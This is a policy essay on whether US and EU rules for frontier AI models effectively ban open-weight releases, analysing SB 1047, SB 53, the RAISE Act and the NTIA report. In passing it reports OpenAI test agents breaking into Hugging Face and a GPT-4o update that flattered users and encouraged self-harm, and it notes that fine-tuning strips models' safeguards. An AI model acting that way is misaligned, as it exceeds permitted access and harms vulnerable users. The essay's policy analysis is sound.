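# Why rules aimed at closed frontier AI models are called a ban on open source

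## Open models, closed models and four meanings of "ban"

Since 2024, American legislators and officials have proposed rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. Several of these rules impose duties only on companies that keep their models closed, which means they hold the models on their own computers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the models themselves for anyone to download, run and change. Opponents have still called these closed-model rules a ban on open source.

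In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the safety of frontier models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi writes that the first analysis he saw conceded that the bill does not kill open source, but condemned it anyway because the regulator could move its thresholds. He complains that it does not help to answer that such a bill "in practice imposes zero restrictions on open models" and puts strong and expensive requirements on the closed laboratories. This is one side's account, and he had not yet read the whole bill when he wrote it. The two camps could both be right, because people use the word "ban" both for what a bill requires today and for what a regulator could later do with it.

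### What weights are, and what publishing them changes

A language model has an architecture (the layout of its calculations), code to run it, and weights. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. SiliconANGLE compares them to dials. When training ends, the weights are fixed, and the developer has them in a very large file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

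The developer of a closed model keeps the file of weights. Users send questions to the developer's servers through an app or an API (a connection by which one program sends requests to another), and the servers send back answers. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all work this way. With both open-weight and closed models, the weights are the finished product, and the developer usually keeps the blueprint, meaning the training data and training code. CNN's *Open vs. closed* gets this nearly backwards by likening an open-weight model to a blueprint and a closed one to the finished product.

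Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. People download that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and any defect found later stays in every copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release.

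Safeguards are also much less effective on open models. Some are separate filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous content, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them off. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, can remove the refusals. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that reversed those techniques with fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them difficult. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better, at least for technical subjects such as biology, though they also cite an attempt on gpt-oss that did not work.

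Sources disagree about how much this matters in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or motive to strip a model's safeguards, and is more concerned about a few highly motivated people. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-funded actors. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) objects that closed models have the same problem, because customers can fine-tune some of them through the developer's own service or train a new model on their answers (distillation). He is right that the difference is one of degree, but a closed developer can cancel the account of a customer it catches doing this, while an open developer would never find out.

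A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. It can also add a hidden mark to the text or images the model produces, and push a repair to every user at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls, and a repaired version reaches only the users who install it.

The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, because an API doesn't give them enough access. A bank or a hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there. Speakers of a language that no commercial developer cares about can adapt a model to it. Users also don't depend on a vendor's permission. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because,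 CNN reports, the guardrails of the closed models got in the way. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, gives the political version of the argument, that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that opening some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power.

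Whether a legal duty amounts to a ban on open models depends mostly on when it applies. An open developer can test a model before release, write a safety plan and guard the computers during training about as easily as a closed developer can. Monitoring users, patching the model or switching it off after release requires control that the open developer has given up.

### From hosted access to open source

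Open and closed are the ends of a range. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball lists four modes of distribution: hosted inference, where the developer runs the model and serves it through an API or a web page; on-device distribution, where the model runs on the customer's phone or laptop; open-weights release; and open-source release, which adds the code and the training data under a recognised open-source licence. A developer can also begin with partial access and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up, or let selected researchers examine the weights without posting them online. The weights can leak under such arrangements. thezvi's cautionary example is Llama 1, for which Meta gave download links to a large number of people.

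The strictest widely known definition of an open model comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the open source definition for ordinary software. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Because those freedoms mean little without the materials, the developer must also supply the "preferred form" for making modifications. For machine learning, that consists of the parameters, including the weights, the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

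The data requirement caused the most argument while the definition was being written. Some people wanted every developer to release all its training data. The Initiative declined, arguing that a hospital could then never build open-source AI, because it may train on patient records but may not publish them. The definition instead requires developers to share the data they lawfully can, list the data that others can find or buy and say where to get it, and describe in detail the data that nobody may share.

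Few well-known models meet the standard. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of which come from research groups. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. The Initiative describes these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) also list IBM's Granite as failing, along with "many other commercially-produced systems".

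Most of what people call open-source AI in political arguments is only open-weight, and "open-weight" is the accurate term for what is in dispute. A bill's supporter could correctly say that it cannot ban open-source frontier models because hardly any exist, but that would not address the complaint, because critics are using "open source" to mean models whose weights they can download.

A legislature that wants to treat open models differently has to define them. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the European Union's AI Act does not define open source as such. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the four articles that contain the Act's open-source exemptions. To qualify, a general-purpose model must meet two conditions. Its licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, so a licence for non-commercial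 use alone is not enough. Its developer must also publish the weights, with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. These conditions require more than open weights alone but less than the Open Source Initiative does.

| What the developer must provide | Open-weight, as the political debate uses it | EU AI Act exemption | Open Source Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
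| Information on the architecture | Not as part of the definition | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Detailed information on training data | No | No, though a separate duty requires a summary | Yes |
| Licence to use, modify and share | Often with restrictions | Yes | Yes, for any purpose |

A developer that qualifies is exempt from some transparency duties, which openness partly fulfils anyway. It does not have to draw up technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse such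 a model from the Act's obligations, and the Commission's *General FAQ* adds that its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure.

### Thresholds, and three ways to reach only closed models

Legislators who worry about catastrophe want to regulate a handful of companies and leave students and start-ups alone, so they set a threshold above which a rule applies. They usually base it on training compute, revenue, spending or tested capability.

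Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in FLOP. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which appears in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. It also fits derivative models badly, since someone who fine-tunes another company's model adds very little compute of their own.

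Money is even easier to measure, but a threshold based on it is easier to get wrong. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could train frontier models and escape a test based on revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act therefore uses a spending threshold as well as a revenue threshold. Another July 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with large amounts of compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. thezvi notes that a test on past revenue leaves every new model uncovered on its first day. A capability test comes closest to what legislators care about, but nobody knows the result until the model exists, and people can dispute how capability is tested.

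The choice of threshold affects whether a rule covers open developers. A compute threshold applies regardless of whether the developer later releases the weights. A threshold based on revenue from a single model tends to exempt open developers, because a company that gives a model away earns little from it, and cloud firms that charge to run copies keep that revenue. A threshold based on the whole company's revenue would cover Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, whether or not it publishes its weights.

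A rule can end up binding only closed developers in three ways.

A rule can be closed-only *by wording*, where the text names closed models or exempts open ones. An invented example would read, "Before release, a developer shall submit for testing any frontier model whose weights it does not intend to publish." The White House testing framework of August 2026 is reportedly closed-only in this way.

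A rule can be closed-only *by construction*, where the text does not mention openness but regulates something that only a closed developer does: "A company that serves its own frontier model to customers shall be able to suspend that service within one hour." An open developer that also runs a paid service would have to comply for that service, but not for the copies on other people's machines. The rule's reach also depends heavily on whom it binds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas a rule that bound every host would reach each cloud company that runs an open model.

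A rule can also be closed-only *in effect*, when its text covers everyone but only closed developers have so far exceeded its threshold. An example is "Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP shall publish a safety plan."

A rule that is closed-only by wording or by construction stays that way until somebody rewrites it, but one that is closed-only in effect can start to bind open developers without any amendment, once one of them trains a big enough model. How soon that happens depends on whether the threshold measures capability or compute. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, and Alexander puts the gap at about six months, so if a capability threshold catches only closed models today, an open model will probably cross it within a year. A compute threshold may catch only closed models for longer, because open developers who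 match last year's closed models with less compute stay under it.

### Four senses of "ban"

In July 2026, American technology companies published an open letter supporting open weights. Anton Leicht, whom thezvi quotes on the letter, wrote that "no one is trying to ban OS" (open source). He then wrote that there is a level and spread of risk that nation states will not tolerate in open-source form. He is denying a general ban but predicting a ban on the most dangerous models. Supporters and opponents of regulation both switch between meanings of "ban" in this way. Readers can avoid this confusion by asking what the writer means by the word each time and what would count as evidence for the claim.

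A *literal ban* is a legal prohibition on publishing, downloading, hosting or using open weights. The evidence for one is a clause in the law that forbids one of those acts and is backed by a penalty. If no such clause exists, the claim of a ban is false. A requirement to get approval before release also belongs here if the authority may refuse, because a refusal prohibits that model's release. The scope of a ban should always be stated, since a law might forbid all open models, only those from one country, or only those that fail a test. Without the scope, MacCarthy could be quoted as either supporting or opposing a ban. He calls banning open models in general "a terrible idea", but he also says the government should outlaw particular ones that fail a safety assessment and enforce this through platforms like Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

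A *de facto ban* is a duty that a developer cannot meet once it has published the weights. The test is whether any duty in the text requires control over copies that other people hold, as a duty to shut down every running copy would. The claim that a rule is a de facto ban fails if the text limits the duty to copies under the developer's own control, or if the developer can meet every duty before release. The sponsor's intentions are not evidence either way. Alexander writes that a few AI safety groups have proposed policies incompatible with open weights and regard the damage as collateral. Such a policy would bind a developer just as much as one intended to stop open releases.

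The hard cases concern modification. Enough fine-tuning removes any safeguard, so a duty to guarantee that nobody can remove them would amount to a ban on publishing any model it covers. A duty to take reasonable steps against removal would not, provided that developers can find out what "reasonable" means. An intermediate rule would require developers to test the model in the altered state that an attacker would produce, and to withhold it if it then proves dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. An open developer can run this test but may fail it where a closed developer with the same model would pass, because the closed developer's filters count towards the result. The rule would then ban the open release of that model, while developers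 of weaker models that pass would only have to pay for the test.

A *chilling effect* occurs when cost, liability or uncertainty leads developers to withhold weights they may lawfully publish. The AI Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for open AI, used the phrase against New York's RAISE Act, and a contributor to Reason predicted that California's SB 1047 would lead developers to keep their models closed because they feared liability for what others did with them. Such claims are forecasts about behaviour, so reading the statute can't settle them. The size of the penalties, the vagueness of the standard and the presence or absence of a safe harbour can make them more or less plausible. To confirm a claim, we would need evidence of what developers did, such as a developer cancelling or delaying a release and giving the rule as its reason, or releases falling where the rule applies and not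 elsewhere. If covered developers go on publishing at the same rate after the law takes effect, that counts heavily against the claim.

Such evidence is hard to interpret because companies change their minds about openness for commercial reasons. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, but MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that it planned to release those of version 1.2. If a new law had been passed between the two decisions, one side or the other would have attributed the change to it.

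*Later extension* is the possibility that someone will widen a rule that now spares open models. In July 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, discussed a rumoured executive order that would probably affect only Chinese models and government use, and remarked that "this is how the dominoes start to fall". Every law could be extended, since a legislature can always amend it, so anyone raising this objection has to show that the particular rule makes extension easier. A clause that lets a regulator redefine the covered models without a new vote would make it easier. A clause that only lets an official raise a compute threshold would not, because a higher threshold can only reduce the number of developers covered.

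The critics can also fairly point to evidence that somebody wants the rules extended to open models. MacCarthy explicitly argues that the government should extend its closed-only review to them. A California statute about labelling AI-generated content may also offer a precedent. According to *SB 1000*, a post on a software blog, a 2026 bill would amend the state's AI Transparency Act, in operation only since August of that year, in a way that matters to anyone who ships model weights or hosts someone else's. This is one blogger's reading, and the statute does not concern catastrophic risk, but the sequence is the one the critics describe.

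thezvi has two answers. A government that wanted to stop open models already has other tools, he argues, so a narrow bill adds nothing to its power. He also thinks the critics are asking for the impossible, because no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also promise that anybody may upload any open model whatever the government later decides. The second answer is strong against a critic who wants a permanent guarantee. The first is weaker than it looks. A bill can leave the government's ultimate powers where they were and still supply an agency, a set of definitions and a routine of review, all of which make the next step cheaper, and Lambert's worry is about habit: "It's hard to unwind new habits motivated by fear." Whether a given bill supplies them is something a reader can check in its text.

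## California's SB 1047 and duties an open developer could not meet

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from very large AI models, and a month later the governor vetoed it. The bill covered both open and closed models. Opponents could point to duties for open developers already in the text, some of which concerned copies of a model that other people would hold. Critics had made a similar complaint about a draft federal law a year earlier.

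### The Center for AI Policy's draft

That draft came from the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington. Its director, Thomas Larsen (2023), in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, described the aim as building a "stop button for AI" into the US government. A federal authority would monitor AI hardware and license the development of frontier models, and developers would be strictly liable for severe harms, without proof of fault. A model counted as frontier if it met any of several tests. The two that caused most of the trouble were training on more than a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

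The Center for AI Policy (2023) claimed that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where it announced them, checked the tests against existing open models. Falcon, Qwen, StarCoder and nearly all the Llama models had been trained on at least a trillion tokens, and dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70. One critic searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2", got 3,276 results, and concluded that each model would have to go through government review.

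Larsen explained that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%, and that the Center had deliberately put the line just above that score. He said restricting weaker models would achieve little, since anyone could use Llama 2 instead, but somebody might build a stronger open model into something dangerous. He added that the line could move up before the law passed, as open models improved.

The Center dropped the token test, promised to exempt existing open models, and planned a lower tier of models whose developers would only have to report. It also changed its description of who would be affected to "a few technical labs" and "people working with their models". The critics had been right about the definition, but they had not changed the Center's mind about open releases. The same reply, which its writer marked as personal opinion, called open-sourcing models at the current frontier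 dangerous and stated an intention to stop open developers from pushing that frontier further. Anyone who later suspected that safety advocates wanted to restrict open models could point to advocates who had openly said so.

One commenter in this exchange did use the word "banned", but about training in general. The commenter reasoned that if developers needed approval for every training run above a certain size, then "everything is banned at that scale" except what the authority approved. That fairly describes a licensing rule, and it applies to OpenAI as much as to anyone who publishes weights.

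### The bill as introduced

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the bill's co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Center for AI Policy was not a co-sponsor. The bill did not require a licence.

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, whatever it cost to train. The second test was more worrying for open developers. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so a performance standard fixed at the 2024 level would have covered smaller and smaller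 companies.

A developer's duties depended on whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, or enabling at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer that made the determination and certified it under penalty of perjury was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

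The bill also offered an easier route. A developer could make a positive determination for a new model solely because it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one. An open developer a year behind the closed laboratories might have qualified fairly easily this way, provided that the laboratories' own models had received positive determinations.

A developer that could not make the determination would have had to be able, before training, to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The text did not specify which person. If it meant the developer, an open developer could have complied by switching off its own machines. But a cautious lawyer would have had to plan for it to mean anyone. The developer would then have needed a way to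 shut down the model on strangers' computers, and the duty would have been a de facto ban on openly releasing any model without a determination.

The duties about derivative models were also hard to meet. Before release, the developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. It also had to set requirements for anyone who built derivatives, and to keep reviewing its safeguards, as reasonably necessary, so that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. The developer of a truly dangerous open model could not have ensured this, and could only have argued about how far the word "reasonable" excused its failure.

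Courts could award damages and impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If there was harm or an imminent threat, a court could also order the developer to delete the weights, but this would do little good once thousands of people had copies.

The drafters do not seem to have been hostile to open source in general. The bill set up an advisory committee on open-source AI, which was to consider tax credits for open developers whose models fell below the threshold. But the bill did not exempt open developers whose models were above the threshold.

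### What the amendments changed

The legislature rewrote much of this over the next six months. The original bill had asked developers to exclude the possibility that a model had hazardous capabilities. An intermediate version asked for "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked them, and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". In June, Wiener announced that a developer would not be responsible for a version of its model that someone else had fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original training compute. Amendments proposed in a California State Assembly committee then removed the limited duty exemption. This did not clearly help open developers, because it also removed the easy route for models behind the frontier.

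The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses at the end of August, no longer had a performance test. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

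The original definition would have reached more models as computing got cheaper, and the cost test reversed this. Once a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, models of that size drop out of the law. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board that had one seat for the open-source community. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which moved only with inflation. A regulator who wanted to reach hobbyists or university laboratories would have had to go back to the legislature, which is a good answer to the fear that the law would later be extended.

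"Full shutdown" now meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not cover a copy on somebody else's computer, which the developer did not control.

| Duty | As introduced | As passed | Could a developer perform it after publishing the weights? |
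|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Test for hazardous capabilities, allowing for later modification | Assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and record the tests | Yes, before release |
| Keep a safety plan | Plan, yearly review and certification | Plan, yearly outside audit from 2026, signed statement of compliance | Yes, at a cost |
| Shut the model down | All copies held by "a person" | Training, and copies the developer controls | As introduced, perhaps not; as passed, yes |
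| Report incidents within 72 hours | Any that affect a covered model | Any that affect the model or derivatives the developer controls | Yes, for those it learns about |
| Prevent harm from derivatives | Reasonable safeguards | Reasonable care to put in appropriate safeguards | Only in part, since others can remove them |
| Make harms traceable to the model | So far as reasonably possible | Reasonable care, so far as reasonably possible | Hardly, though the duty allows for that |
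| Withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remains | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only by not publishing |

Several duties in the final bill covered only what the developer controlled, but the duties to prevent harm were broader. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model or its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, with no exception for derivatives controlled by other people. The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reported that the attorney general could hold developers liable for harm from models "they directly control". That description is accurate for the shutdown duty but too narrow for liability.

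SB 1047 made developers liable for breaking its duties, so the liability was not strict. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's liability section. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider factors such as the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similar models. A developer that did well on these factors would have had a good defence even if a stranger later misused its model. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If the developer lost, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm was at most 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a model whose compute cost $100 million. Damages were additional and had no stated limit. An open developer could not use a licence to make downloaders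 responsible instead, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability in exchange for access.

### Howard's dilemma

The most careful argument that the bill would stop open releases came in June 2024, before the last amendments. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024) distinguished releasing a model (handing over its weights and code) from deploying it (running it in a system that people use). Howard, who co-invented an early method for fine-tuning language models, based much of his case on how cheap fine-tuning is. Weights do nothing until somebody deploys them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly deploy and seldom release, so a law about release mainly affects their open competitors.

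He then argued that SB 1047 failed on either reading of its definition of an AI model. The bill defined one as a system that works out, from its input, how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. On one reading, the law covered almost no large models. A base model, which is what a developer has after the long first stage of training, only predicts missing words, so Howard thought the definition excluded it. The finished products that people build on a base model would also fall outside the law, because more than 99% of the computing goes into the base model and the later stages fall far below 10^26.

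If a court or an amendment instead extended the law to base models, developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Anyone can fine-tune an open model to do nearly anything, so no developer could show that one was safe, and the law would block every open model above the threshold.

Howard's example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that gave the Communist Party's line on Taiwan and the Uyghurs. An independent group fine-tuned it using about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version answered questions on both topics quite differently. Under Wiener's 25% rule, the original developer would have remained responsible for the altered model.

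He proposed regulating the deployment of systems, not the release of models. He later added a note that, according to the Assembly's privacy committee, the definition he had criticised was originally meant for systems. He took this as support for his proposal.

The first half of the dilemma is weak. A base model produces text from an input, and that text can influence things as soon as somebody connects the model to them. The bill also treated a fine-tuned model as a derivative of a covered model, which makes little sense unless the original model was already covered. A judge would have had little reason to choose a reading in which the law did almost nothing, especially since the introduced version required courts to construe it liberally.

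The second half is better, but Howard overstated what developers had to prove. Even the first version of the bill covered only a short list of catastrophes and did not ask them to show that a model could do no harm. If a model lacks the biology knowledge to help with a weapon, removing its refusals does not add that knowledge. Howard's Qwen example shows how easily people can change the opinions and tone of a model's answers, but not that a few hours of fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill the model never had. The argument holds for models that already have such a skill and are only trained not to use it.

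### What other critics claimed

Before the Assembly's vote, the politicians and academics quoted in Reason mostly predicted how developers would respond to SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that the bill held a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, and she expected developers to stop releasing open models as a result. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, warned that it would "shackle open-source development" by making programmers hesitant to write code and collaborate. Students and faculty at the University of California, along with researchers from more than 20 other institutions, feared that it would discourage the open releases their research depended on.

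These are claims about a chilling effect. Howard went further. By "block" he meant that developers would be unable to comply, which is a de facto ban. The article in Reason ended by calling the bill a "death knell" for open-source AI, but its reasons were about liability and paperwork, which support Lofgren's prediction better than that phrase. None of these critics pointed to a clause that prohibited open release as such, and the bill had none.

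While the final text was on the governor's desk, Fenwick lawyers Meyer and Tsang (2024) examined it in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. They wrote that the boundary of "control" might remain unclear for a model whose weights were public. They also saw no settled way to define reasonable protection against "unsafe post-training modifications" in a model that its developer intends the public to modify. They concluded that this uncertainty might hinder the release of powerful open models, a claim more modest than Howard's and probably more accurate.

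### The sponsor's reply, and what survived the amendments

Wiener answered in an open letter, which Howard quotes in part. He said he had deliberately written the bill so that open-source developers could comply, and that almost all of them would face "literally no requirements at all". Those who trained models more powerful than any yet released would have to test for a few extremely dangerous capabilities and, if they found one, put reasonable safeguards in place.

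He was right about the numbers. According to Meyer and Tsang, no publicly known model had used more than 5 × 10^25 operations as of April 2024, which is half the threshold. The bill's duties would not have applied to any open model then available, including Llama 3 70B, or to students who fine-tuned one. Meta, the open developer most likely to cross the threshold, could afford an audit.

The letter's argument was weakest at its last step, where a developer that has found a dangerous capability installs a safeguard. Howard replied that a developer can install safeguards in a system but has no equivalent for a model. That is slightly too strong, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the data before training. But a developer that discovers the problem in a finished model has few options left.

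The amendment on fine-tuning did not help much. Both versions relieved the original developer only when somebody else had used an enormous amount of compute to change the model. If Howard's figure of 0.03% holds for compute as well as time, a similar alteration to a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the final bill's threshold. The amendment therefore left the original developer responsible for small changes by others, such as removing a model's refusals.

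The bill's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars was neither a new covered model nor, under that clause, a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, and an open developer would have been unwise to rely on it, since the attorney general could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm. The bill also required the safety plan to describe how the developer tested for the risks of later modification.

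After the amendments, the shutdown duty did not cover ordinary downloaded copies, so the objection to it no longer applied. A developer could arguably still control a copy in unusual cases, for instance where a licence let it revoke a user's permission. Anyone who still claimed in September 2024 that the bill required a kill switch in every copy was describing one reading of the February version.

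The objection about derivatives remained partly valid. The bill's testing procedure took safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a company with a closed model that could help someone make a biological weapon might well have concluded that its filters reduced the risk to a reasonable level. A company that wanted to publish the weights of an equally capable model would have had to conclude that the risk was still unreasonable, so SB 1047 prohibited open release of such a model while allowing closed release.

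Supporters could reply that a law against catastrophe ought to keep dangerous models closed. It is hard to think of a version of the bill that took the risk seriously and still let a company publish such a model. That would have been a stronger argument than promising that open developers could comply, since the developer of a dangerous model could comply only by keeping it closed.

For every other covered model, the bill would have meant tests, audits and some legal uncertainty. We can't know how much this would have discouraged developers, because the law never took effect. The financial penalty was small compared with the budget of a company that spends $100 million on one training run, but damages after a disaster might have been large. "Unreasonable risk" also had no settled meaning for open weights. Lofgren's prediction was plausible for a cautious company, though ordinary negligence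 law might also make such a company hesitate to publish a potentially dangerous model.

### The NTIA report

On 30 July 2024, while the Assembly was considering the bill, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the federal government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of currently available systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department, which includes NTIA, to study open weights, and NTIA received more than 330 public comments.

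NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three courses the agency had considered: restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor them and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. According to NTIA's *Recommendations*, the agency chose the second because the evidence on marginal risk (the danger open weights add to what exists without them) was not enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A prohibition would also have cut off the research that might settle the question.

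Critics of SB 1047 cited the NTIA report as support, and it does support them on the burden of proof. NTIA wanted the government to gather evidence before restricting anything, whereas California would have required developers to assess the danger themselves and hold back a model if they found too much. But the report and the bill were closer on substance than the critics suggested. NTIA advised against restricting models that already existed, and the California bill left all of those alone. NTIA also acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future models. It listed possible later measures, up to a complete ban on distributing a model, and wanted criteria for which open models should be tested before their developers published the weights.

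NTIA urged the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the authority, because the best closed models show what open ones will be able to do later. It called the time between a closed model's gaining an ability and an open model's matching it the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during that interval. Such an audit rule would burden only closed developers, but part of its purpose would be to tell the government when to restrict open models. The suspicion that closed-only rules are a first step towards rules on open models therefore has some basis. But NTIA also insisted that restricting open weights "should require significant evidence of risk", so it was not treating the audits as an excuse for restrictions.

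### The veto

Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, was that it selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or was used in a high-risk setting.

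Newsom's veto message does not mention open source or open weights. He may have listened to Lofgren and Li in private, but opponents of later bills cannot cite his stated reasons as a finding that SB 1047 would have harmed open models. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that the state must adopt safety protocols, as long as they were based on evidence about what AI systems can do. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's co-sponsors called the veto a setback and promised to continue. Wiener's narrower SB 53 followed in 2025.

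Open developers had little reason to welcome Newsom's objection to the $100 million threshold. The threshold kept nearly all of them outside the bill, and a law that also covered the smaller, specialised models he worried about would have applied to many more of them.

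## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: who crosses the threshold

After the veto of SB 1047, California and New York each enacted a law on frontier models that places far fewer demands on developers than that bill would have. Newsom signed Scott Wiener's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. City & State New York (2025) reported that her opening proposal followed SB 53 almost word for word. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main campaign on behalf of open source opposed the June version, which was very different from the rewritten law.

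### Two thresholds and two tiers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the whole statute. The statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A developer in this group is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

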